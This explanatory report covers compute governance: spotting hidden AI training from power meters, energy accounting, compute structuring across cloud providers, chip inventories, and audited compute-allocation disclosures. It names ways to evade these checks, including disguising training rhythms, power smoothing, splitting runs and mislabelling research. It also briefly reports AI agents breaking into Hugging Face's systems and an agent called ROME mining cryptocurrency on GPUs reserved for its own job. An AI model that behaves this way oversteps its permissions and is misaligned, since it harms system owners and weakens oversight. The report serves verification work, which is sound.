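The paper does not establish the smallest share of a facility's power at which training is detectable. The dominant run normally had 90% of the peak AI power. When the researchers reduced this to 20%, the detector still raised an alarm every time, but the other 80% went to smaller training and fine-tuning runs, which have their own rhythms. The result therefore doesn't show that the detector could find a run with 20% of the power in a facility otherwise doing inference. In a separate test, three classifiers that combined several measurements always detected a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

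A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every facility. To reduce this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings. For each one, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference recordings that scored at least as high, and converted it into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The software multiplies the e values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with p = 0.01 gives e = 5, so five in a row would raise an alarm after 25 minutes. A recording that outscored all 5,000 would give about 35, and two of those would be enough. An ordinary recording with p = 0.5 gives 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days of declared work, the software raised three false alarms.

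The researchers also tested eight kinds of disguise. Against the most effective, the combined test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. In a small training experiment, a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computation to reach the same result when this disguise was used. Better tuning reduced the increase to 81%. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would need a similar increase.

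### Evidence from real power systems

Measurements on a real grid suggest that power swings caused by computing can be detected from outside a data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews a yearlong record by Dominion, an electricity company in Virginia, that showed power swings at about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the swings for a grid stability problem and later traced them to computing work. The type of recorder used often reports 30 or 60 times a second, well above the two readings a second that the Viterbi detector needs.

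The Dominion record gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it does not test the detector. Ko and Zhu could not supply these rates because measurements from the newest data centres were not public. They took their figures from published studies of GPUs and smaller systems.

A more recent public dataset is also unsuitable because its building-meter readings are too infrequent to show a one-second training rhythm. In *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures*, Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato (2026) recorded a research data centre in Trieste for 28 days. They read most server sensors once a second but the building's meters only every 30 seconds, because faster readings were unreliable.

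### What weakens the signal

Slow meters miss the repeated rise and fall in power during training because each reading can cover a whole training step. If a meter averages over one second and each step takes one second, every reading includes the same mixture of high and low power, so the readings look steady. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Some meters filter out fast changes before taking a reading, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

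Training runs with long steps can also fall below the detector's frequency range. Llama 3 405B took about 6.2 seconds per step, or 0.16 Hz, which is too low for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step for large runs, so Llama 3's step time would not be unusual. A slow rhythm also produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, which the detector might find, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs this slow. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but a frame would have to last about 100 seconds to contain 16 of Llama 3's steps. Reinforcement learning steps can be even longer. A typical step in the CantoneseLLM training described earlier took 462 seconds, longer than the entire five-minute recording.

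Splitting a data centre's GPUs among several unsynchronised jobs weakens the power signal from each job. If one run makes the facility's power swing by 30 megawatts (MW), ten equal runs sharing the same GPUs would each cause swings of about 3 MW at their own frequencies. The strength of a spectral line is proportional to the square of the swing, so each run's line would be 1% as strong as the single run's.

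Batteries can obscure the power rhythm of training steps much more than ordinary power supplies do. According to Cheerla, ordinary supplies spread a sudden change in GPU power over roughly 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with a one-second step. *EasyRider* (2026) describes filters and batteries for server racks that turn an 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A meter on the grid side of such a rack would probably record little of a one-second rhythm.

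Operators have good reasons to install power-smoothing equipment, so smoothing is not evidence of hidden training. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that power swings have grown along with the size of training runs. Nvidia has added controls to its GB200 chips that limit how quickly power changes and keep it above a minimum, so that generators have time to adjust.

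Grid rules may make smoothing more common. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's power swings to 10 MW in each 0.1 Hz band between 0.1 and 5 Hz, a range that includes all the frequencies the detector uses. A training run that peaks at 100 MW and drops by 30% would swing by 30 MW, so its operator might have to remove about two thirds of the swing. The remaining 10 MW would still be well above the noise of a good meter. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a filter that removed half of the signal near a typical training frequency had almost no effect on detection. A filter that removed at least 90% around 1.0–1.2 Hz reduced detection to 45–63%.

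If a battery smooths the load, the verifier can put its meter between the battery and the GPUs. The verifier can also measure the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries are inside server racks, the verifier would need more meters, placed much closer to the chips.

### Other work with a regular rhythm

A spectral line shows that a process in the facility is repeating, but that process may not be training. The researchers simulated five other loads, including scientific software that repeats a calculation and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. All three of their classifiers labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A large batch of model evaluations could produce a similar rhythm.

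The hardware can also produce a spectral line. The power controls on their A100 created one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied, whether or not the GPU was training a model. That range includes the frequency of Dominion's swings, although the controls on thousands of GPUs would probably act at different times, so their effects would partly cancel out. A verifier could record the lines that each facility's equipment produces in advance, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. The verifier would need access to the building to identify these lines and would have to update the list when the equipment changed.

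If an agreement allows some training, the detector will find the allowed training too. The rhythm in the power draw does not show whether a run is the declared one or how much computation it used. The verifier has to use total energy to estimate the amount of computation.

### Comparing metered energy with job records

Energy accounting ignores the rhythm and compares the electricity a facility used with the amount its job records predict:

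predicted energy = PUE × (energy for jobs + energy for idle GPUs + energy for storage and networks)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power conversion add 20% to the equipment's energy use. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025), which proposes charging researchers for energy, suggests multiplying the equipment's energy use by PUE to account for differences in cooling.

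Take the earlier cluster of 1,000 GPUs, where someone used 500 GPU-hours outside the scheduler and Slurm counted them as idle. Suppose a busy GPU and its share of the server use 1.0 kilowatt-hour (kWh) per hour, an idle one uses 0.3 kWh, and GPUs under repair are switched off. The job records predict this for the day:

| Use of energy | kWh |
|---|---|
| 20,400 GPU-hours of recorded jobs | 20,400 |
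| 2,200 GPU-hours recorded as idle | 660 |
| Storage and networks | 2,400 |
| Cooling and power conversion (20%) | 4,692 |
| Predicted total | 28,152 |

The meter reads 28,572 kWh, which is 420 kWh or 1.5% more than predicted. The hidden program caused all of the excess, because each of its 500 hours used 0.7 kWh more than an idle hour, plus 20% for cooling. But the investigator does not know this, and warm weather could also have caused an excess this large. If it had raised the PUE from 1.20 to 1.22, the data centre would have used 469 kWh more than predicted even without the hidden program.

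Uncertainty about each job's power draw is a bigger problem. Pasianotto and colleagues cite comparisons in which servers' own power readings differed from external meters by around 5%. An error of that size in the measured power of the recorded jobs would change the prediction by 1,224 kWh, nearly three times the excess. If the sensors always read too low or always read too high, collecting more days of data would not remove the error.

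If the investigator knows only that the PUE was between 1.17 and 1.23 and that the estimate for jobs was accurate to within 5%, honest work could have used from about 26,250 to 30,110 kWh. If it used the lowest amount, someone could run hidden work on all 2,200 supposedly idle GPU-hours and bring the total to only about 28,060 kWh, slightly less than the original prediction.

Readings from the GPUs alone would make the comparison worse. In Trieste, Pasianotto and colleagues found that GPU counters understated the total energy used to run language models by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6, because they left out the rest of the server and the cooling. An investigator who compared those counters with the building's meter would be unable to account for 58–78% of the energy.

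*Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a system that estimates the energy each job uses and counts the rest of the machine's energy as overhead. The energy used by an unrecorded program would probably be counted as overhead too, which could hide the program.

In a separate study of energy limits, Kimpson and colleagues found that overhead was a problem even on one GPU. They attribute about 70% of the 5.9% limit described earlier to uncertainty about the GPU's idle power. In a whole facility, cooling and power conversion would add to this uncertainty. The study gives no limit for many GPUs, because it would depend on how the operator divided the declared work among them.

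Energy accounting could also miss training that replaced inference if both used the same amount of power. The rhythm detector is designed for that case, but it would probably not find the hidden program in the example, which used only about 2% of the cluster.

Meters on individual servers could detect the hidden computation. Suppose the 500 hidden GPU-hours all ran on three eight-GPU servers that the records list as idle. Each server would have used about 174 kWh that day, rather than the 58 or so expected if it were idle. A 5% measurement error could not explain a threefold difference, and the investigator would know which machines to inspect. If the program had shared servers with recorded jobs, the difference would have been much smaller and perhaps within the measurement error.

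## Training split across providers or run on unlisted machines

A cluster's records can balance perfectly while a large training run goes unnoticed, because the run may have used several companies' clusters or machines missing from every list. Suppose three cloud companies each report that the same customer did 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 100 days. At 40% MFU, each company would have supplied about 2.8 million H100 hours, or 1,170 GPUs running the whole time. Every hour has a job record and a paying customer, so none of the companies has any unattributed time to investigate. Each total is also below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the three together are above it:

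3 × (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the customer trained one model, it should have reported that model, but if it trained three of equal size, each is well below the threshold.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing or altering AI workloads to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking a large payment into smaller ones so that no bank has to report it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to detect compute structuring. It extends the proposals in *Governing Through the Cloud*, of which Tim Fist was also a main author. Fist is at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and Emmanouil Seferis wrote the 2026 paper with support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

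The paper considers three scenarios. A developer might train a model in stages at different companies, each stage starting from the previous one's weights. It might train copies of the model at several companies at once and exchange updates between the copies. Or it might disguise training as other work, which telemetry classifiers try to detect.

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
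- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and chip activity without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share reports of large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- The developer wants its model within about 18 months.

They acknowledge that report sharing is only partly in place, and they see the main obstacle as political, since several countries would have to cooperate. The time limit matters because the method cannot stop someone from training very slowly. The method is meant to make a hidden run take three years or more, by which time other developers should have overtaken it.

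The method uses four signals: a job's total operations, its operations per second, the bandwidth between its nodes and the amount of data it exchanges with other jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the software accepts the label. Otherwise it compares the first three signals with thresholds, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as at least "potentially training". The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because the software later adds jobs together. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴. The same ratio would give 10²³ in the example, so all three jobs would count.

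The software then checks every period between the start of a customer's first job and the end of its last. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and combinations of the two. An inspector investigates if the total passes the legal threshold or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. In the example, three consecutive jobs would trigger an inspection because of their total, but three simultaneous jobs would be added together only if they had exchanged enough data.

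### An argument without a test

Seferis and Fist reason through each scenario and conclude that their method would detect it if the assumptions held. This supports the cautious "likely feasible" in their title, but they do not build or test a detector, so they give no detection or false alarm rate.

False alarms could be very common. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in three years takes only about 270 H100s at 40% MFU, so the speed threshold would have to be around that level. Any company serving a popular model would exceed it. The software also adds up consecutive jobs without checking whether they are related, so a customer that trained three unrelated models in a row would look the same as one that trained a single model in three stages. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer hidden runs, and they expect few companies to be large enough to need inspecting.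 The inspector would still have to find out whether the jobs were part of the same training run.

The method could also miss training that needs little communication. Seferis and Fist point out that experiments with infrequent updates have used small models and at most a few dozen GPUs. They argue that training a frontier model this way would still send a large, regular flow of data between sites, even if communication were reduced a thousandfold.

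The figures for Llama 3 405B partly support them. In 100 days of ordinary training, each site would send around 1.1 billion GB of updates. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce this to 2.3 million GB, which a cloud company would almost certainly notice. Scher and Thiergart also allow for hundredfold compression, which would leave about 23,000 GB. Many large customers move that much data for ordinary reasons, so a threshold low enough to catch it would cause even more false alarms.

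Seferis and Fist identify one clear failure case, in which separate jobs barely need to communicate. For example, a developer might train the experts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and combine them at the end. Researchers have reported doing this with small models, but nobody knows whether it would work for frontier models.

### One run or three

An inspector who received the three reports in the example would first have to check the sum for double counting. Cloud companies rent capacity from one another, so if one had resold another's GPUs, both might have reported the same work. The true total would then be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Reports that listed the site, the machines and the dates would expose the duplication.

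If the companies used different chips, the inspector would also have to add up FLOP rather than hours, because chips differ in speed. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the peak 8-bit speed of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about two thirds of an H100's.

If the sum is correct, several kinds of evidence can help to distinguish one run from three:

| Evidence | One run in stages | One run at three sites at once | Three separate models |
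|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Each job starts after the last one ends | The jobs overlap | Either |
| Data passing between sites | One large transfer at each handover | Repeated transfers at regular intervals | Little, or copies of shared datasets |
| Starting weights | Match the previous job's last checkpoint | The same at every site | Usually unrelated |
| Result | One finished model | One finished model | Three finished models |

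The cloud companies could supply the dates and the amount of data transferred. These might raise suspicion, but a customer could also send a large dataset from one company to another between two unrelated projects. Using several companies is not suspicious in itself. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and others.

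Matching weights would be much stronger evidence. If the second job began with exactly the weights that the first one saved, it continued the same training. The customer could let the inspector compare cryptographic fingerprints of the two files without handing over the weights. The training logs should also show the second job's error starting close to where the first job's ended, whereas a new model starts with a high error that falls quickly. An inspector who doubted the logs could re-run a short stretch of training on each side of the handover.

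Cloud companies do not normally see any of this, because it is the customer's private data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building hardware able to prove such details without revealing them would take two to four years. Until then, the inspector would need the customer's cooperation or the legal power to demand the files.

If the customer had trained three experts separately and then combined them, the jobs might look unrelated until the experts were combined. The best evidence would be the finished model, which would contain weights from all three. Whether this counts as one run depends on the law. Under Casper and colleagues' principle of counting all upstream compute, the finished model's total would be at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

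### Cloud companies as record keepers

No single company in the example has enough information to notice the problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives cloud companies four roles: to secure AI systems, keep records of customers' computing, verify what customers tell them and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues compare these roles with the duties of banks and airlines, which already check identities and keep records for governments. They treat reporting to the authorities as a separate duty that a law would have to create. Without that duty, each of the three companies would record its own total, and nobody would add them up.

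Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own machines, so that an AI developer cannot avoid them by calling its training internal. They also warn that developers could move their work to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments take part.

The customer rules that the United States introduced in late 2026 are much narrower. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presents them as a way to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip export controls by renting computing in third countries. The bureau had previously advised that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

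The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% MFU, that many H100s could do 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the threshold in the example.

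Each company in the example supplied 1,170 H100s, so the limit would apply to each of them separately if the customer were Chinese. It would not apply if the customer were American or French and had no such parent company.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as sites connected so that they work as a single pool. This covers a run split across linked sites, but the rule apparently would not add up capacity that one customer rents at unconnected sites.

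The rule covers access through intermediaries, and exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight says that if a data centre cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter is presumed to know about the restricted use. The licence requirement can also apply when a non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company.

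None of this produces a total of the FLOP each customer used, because the licence depends on the capacity available to the customer. An earlier American plan, described in EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, came closer. Proposed in 2024, it would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that might be training large models useful for cyberattacks. It would not have covered American customers either. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator would depend on the developer to declare all three parts.

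### Who uses the chips

Combining reports from every known cloud company would still miss computing on machines outside their records. To find it, a verifier would need a list of AI chips showing where each one is, who owns it and who uses it. No public list of this kind exists, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds:

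| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Source of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Part of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Part of Meta's fleet, possibly some rented |
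| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

An inspector who counted only the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic own would miss almost all of the computing capacity they use. The cloud companies' lists would include these machines, but a machine can change users without moving. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. A list of users made before the agreement would still assign those chips to xAI.

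Google's and Meta's AI labs share chips with the companies' other businesses, which makes each lab's share hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and that 69% of them were running. About half of Google's AI computing served its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using DeepMind's Gemini models. Allowing for this overlap, Epoch puts DeepMind's share of the running chips at 46% (interval 32–67%). Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of Meta's running chips is similarly uncertain, at 52% (interval 33–81%), because Meta also uses AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

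The estimates for rented capacity also depend on indirect evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converted into chips. Another estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gave a similar median of 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, the main source is an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but the figures remain hard to reconcile.

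It is also unclear which company some chips should be counted under. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, using capacity that may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch thinks its OpenAI estimate probably leaves this capacity out, but Epoch includes similar work in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the computing. If each company drew the boundary differently, an inventory could count some chips twice and others not at all.

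These estimates are useful for comparing companies but far too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster. About 800 H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% MFU, and even the narrowest of the five intervals, SpaceXAI's, is 149,000 H100 equivalents wide.

### Finding unlisted machines

Sales records offer another way to count chips:

chips sold = chips at listed sites + chips awaiting installation + retired chips + missing chips

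Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips took three months to install, but only about 12 million if they took six. The assumed installation time alone changes the count by 4 million. A chip in an unlisted building could easily be mistaken for one awaiting installation, just as a hidden program can be mistaken for idle time in Slurm's reports.

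Inspecting only the leading developers would also leave out much of the world's computing capacity. The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the world's 16 million.

The new American rule will improve the records for some chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents can receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report must name the parties, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. A verifier could compare these quantities with the chips found at each site. But the reports cover only deliveries, so they would not show whether someone later moved the chips or rented them to another user.

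The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, but only GPUs covered by American export controls. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. An analyst pointed out that many operators have confidentiality agreements, and that colocation companies, which house other firms' machines, may know little about who uses them. The government expects to put its data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

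Electricity records would help find a large unlisted site, but a small one might not stand out. Epoch AI uses a figure of 1,453 watts per H100, which covers the chip and its share of the other equipment, so 800 H100s would draw about 1.2 megawatts before cooling. That is roughly the average demand of 900 American homes, and an ordinary commercial data centre with no AI chips could use as much. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed in a year would need about 8,000 H100s and 12 megawatts, so investigators would have a better chance of noticing it.

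## Company disclosures of how compute is used

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%.

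### OpenAI's 20% promise

One of Kahn's sources said the team never got a clear metric for the promise. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 GPUs by July 2023. At 20% each year, the team would have had 20,000 GPUs throughout. At 5% a year it would have had 5,000, and if most of the compute came in the fourth year, it might have had only 1,000 until then. Ten months in, OpenAI could have argued that any of these allocations was consistent with its promise.

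The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI's fleet had then grown tenfold, 20,000 GPUs would have been 2% of it.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said the team always got far less than 20%. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problems grew worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of GPUs from the start.

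OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, but the passages Kahn quotes are about testing and safety in general and don't mention the 20%.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside OpenAI could check their account or whether the company had kept its promise. OpenAI could have checked from its job records, by dividing the GPU-hours charged to the team by the total it had secured. An outsider would have needed both numbers, an agreed definition of the share, and independent confirmation of the numbers.

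### What the companies publish now

Anthropic revealed a rough split of its compute spending in October 2026, when it filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the spending down, using its own estimates for free access and research:

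| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Running Claude for free users (upper estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Research, training and staff use (lower estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Research and internal use therefore took about 66% of the spending in the first half of 2026. However, Anthropic calls its compute a single resource shared by all workloads and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation.

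Shares of spending can also differ from shares of machine time. Anthropic uses four kinds of chips, and it says the short-term compute it buys when demand is high usually costs more per unit. If an hour of serving customers cost half as much as an hour of other work, serving customers would take about 43% of the hours with 27% of the spending.

These figures can't reveal unattributed compute either. Anthropic pays for a GPU whether it trains a model, sits idle or runs an intruder's program, and the cost has to go under some heading. The $5.93 billion for research equals the total minus the other two rows. The cost of any unexplained GPU-hours would probably be in that row, just as Slurm counts hidden programs as idle time.

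OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its most capable models after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The software reads a model's written reasoning before the model acts, and classifiers check the model's internal state for anything suspicious.

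This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 promise. It is an estimate of the compute needed for monitoring, relative to the compute being monitored, not an audit of how OpenAI divides its compute. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored 10%, the monitoring would need compute equal to 2% of the total, and if it monitored half, the monitoring would need 10%. The estimate also doesn't cover what OpenAI's other GPUs were doing.

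The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time, as a possible way to track AI progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but two companies could reach the same perplexity with very different amounts of compute.

Google DeepMind shares its chips with the rest of Google, and Epoch AI could only roughly estimate DeepMind's share. None of these figures for the three companies breaks down GPU-hours by kind of workload or includes an unattributed share.

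### A proposal for verified disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to delay developing more capable AI. He and his colleagues call this pacing.

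Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI development would need these disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the rule on machines that nobody monitors. Suppose a rule made companies wait before using a new model for their own research. An auditor would have to know what every internal job was to check that none of them was running the model. The auditor would also have to check that the company was not getting the same help from a model it had released to customers, or from another company's model.

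He also wants the reports to cover small experiments. If a rule delayed only large training runs, researchers could keep finding better methods during the delay and then use them all at once when it ended.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could produce such a report. It would first log every workload with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. The other details depend on the type of workload:

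| Type of workload | User | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; any jobs or AI agents that it started; any agent that started it |
| External inference, for customers | API key or login | Model, tokens and, unless the customer has ruled out storage, the transcript; whether the company will train on the output |
| Internal inference, for staff | API key | The same as for customers, plus any AI research jobs that it launched |
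| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and, if the company may store the monitored text, the transcript; which workloads it monitors |

In one sample entry, the user mchen runs the script train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9, using 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. An auditor with the code and datasets, which ordinary job records lack, would have a much better chance of noticing that an approved script had trained the wrong model.

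The links between jobs would help an auditor trace work that an AI agent had started. The auditor could not use them to catch an agent that misused GPUs already reserved for its own job, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency, because the mining would have no entry. An auditor could use the monitoring entries to add up all the workloads that the monitors covered, which would provide the number missing from OpenAI's 20% estimate.

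### Adding up and classifying the work

Because chips differ in speed, the company converts all its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion ratios can considerably change the share of compute reported for each use. Suppose a company uses 1,000 H100s for research and 1,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to serve customers. Epoch AI counts a Trainium2 as about two thirds of an H100, which puts research at 60% of the compute. If the company counted the two chips as equal, research would appear to take 50%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can redo the calculation with different ones.

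The company then sorts its research into two classes, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities research is any work that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes training better models, testing new algorithms, preparing data, and any internal inference that supports this work. The other class is research that has little effect on capabilities.

Idle compute includes spare machines, downtime and new equipment that has not started work, so it combines what an ordinary compute account lists separately as idle and out-of-service hours. The company estimates this amount. If it did so by subtracting recorded use from total compute, it would count a hidden program's compute as idle.

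Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two imaginary disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Category | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
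| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Sum of the printed figures | 98% | 99% |

The missing 2% in the first example is probably the compute that produced replies to customers on which the company later trained its models. The chart labels this compute separately as 2%, and adding it to the 64% gives 66%, the figure for capabilities research in the website's description of the chart. The second example also fits this explanation, since its total for capabilities is 20%, compared with 19% for research, and the extra percentage point brings the sum to 100%. One description of the first chart instead counts the 2% as part of the 19% for customers, but then the figures would add up to only 98%.

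Neither example has a category for unattributed compute. The closest equivalent is in the written part of the disclosure, where the company would list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the overall error.

### Publishing and checking the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. Besides giving the percentages, it would explain how the company and its auditor arrived at them and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. A project that used twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear.

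This sample would make large-scale mislabelling risky. If 10% of the compute recorded as other research went to capabilities research, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%, though further samples every two weeks would soon raise it. A misleading description could still deceive readers, so the auditor would have to compare the descriptions with the code, the data and what staff said about their work.

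Dean and Larsen would start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to documents where false statements carry serious legal penalties, such as financial reports. They expect executives facing those penalties would make their staff check the numbers carefully. These checks could help uncover a problem that an honest chief executive might not know about, such as a group of employees running an unauthorised project.

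Penalties work less well against a company that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about research that a company labels as something else and about computing outside the company's own records. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are doing neither, because it is easier to hold a company responsible for a specific false statement than for an omission.

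### Misclassified and missing compute

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two parts. The first is to confirm that the visible compute was used as the company claims, because if it wasn't, some of it is misclassified. The second is to make sure that the company has no compute out of the auditor's view, which would be missing from the accounting altogether.

When compute is misclassified, its log entry has the wrong label but the total is still correct. An auditor who suspects an entry can ask for the code, question the owner or repeat part of the job. If compute is missing from the log altogether, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as chip sales, electricity use or bills from cloud companies. Those bills would be essential for auditing OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their machines.

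The sensors discussed in earlier sections are more useful for finding missing compute than for telling capabilities research from safety research, which they are unlikely to be able to do. An experiment that makes a model more honest and one that makes it a better programmer can use the same software on the same chips, with nearly identical power use, even though their data, code and purpose differ.

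Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a measurement from actual audits. In the blog version, they warn that they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

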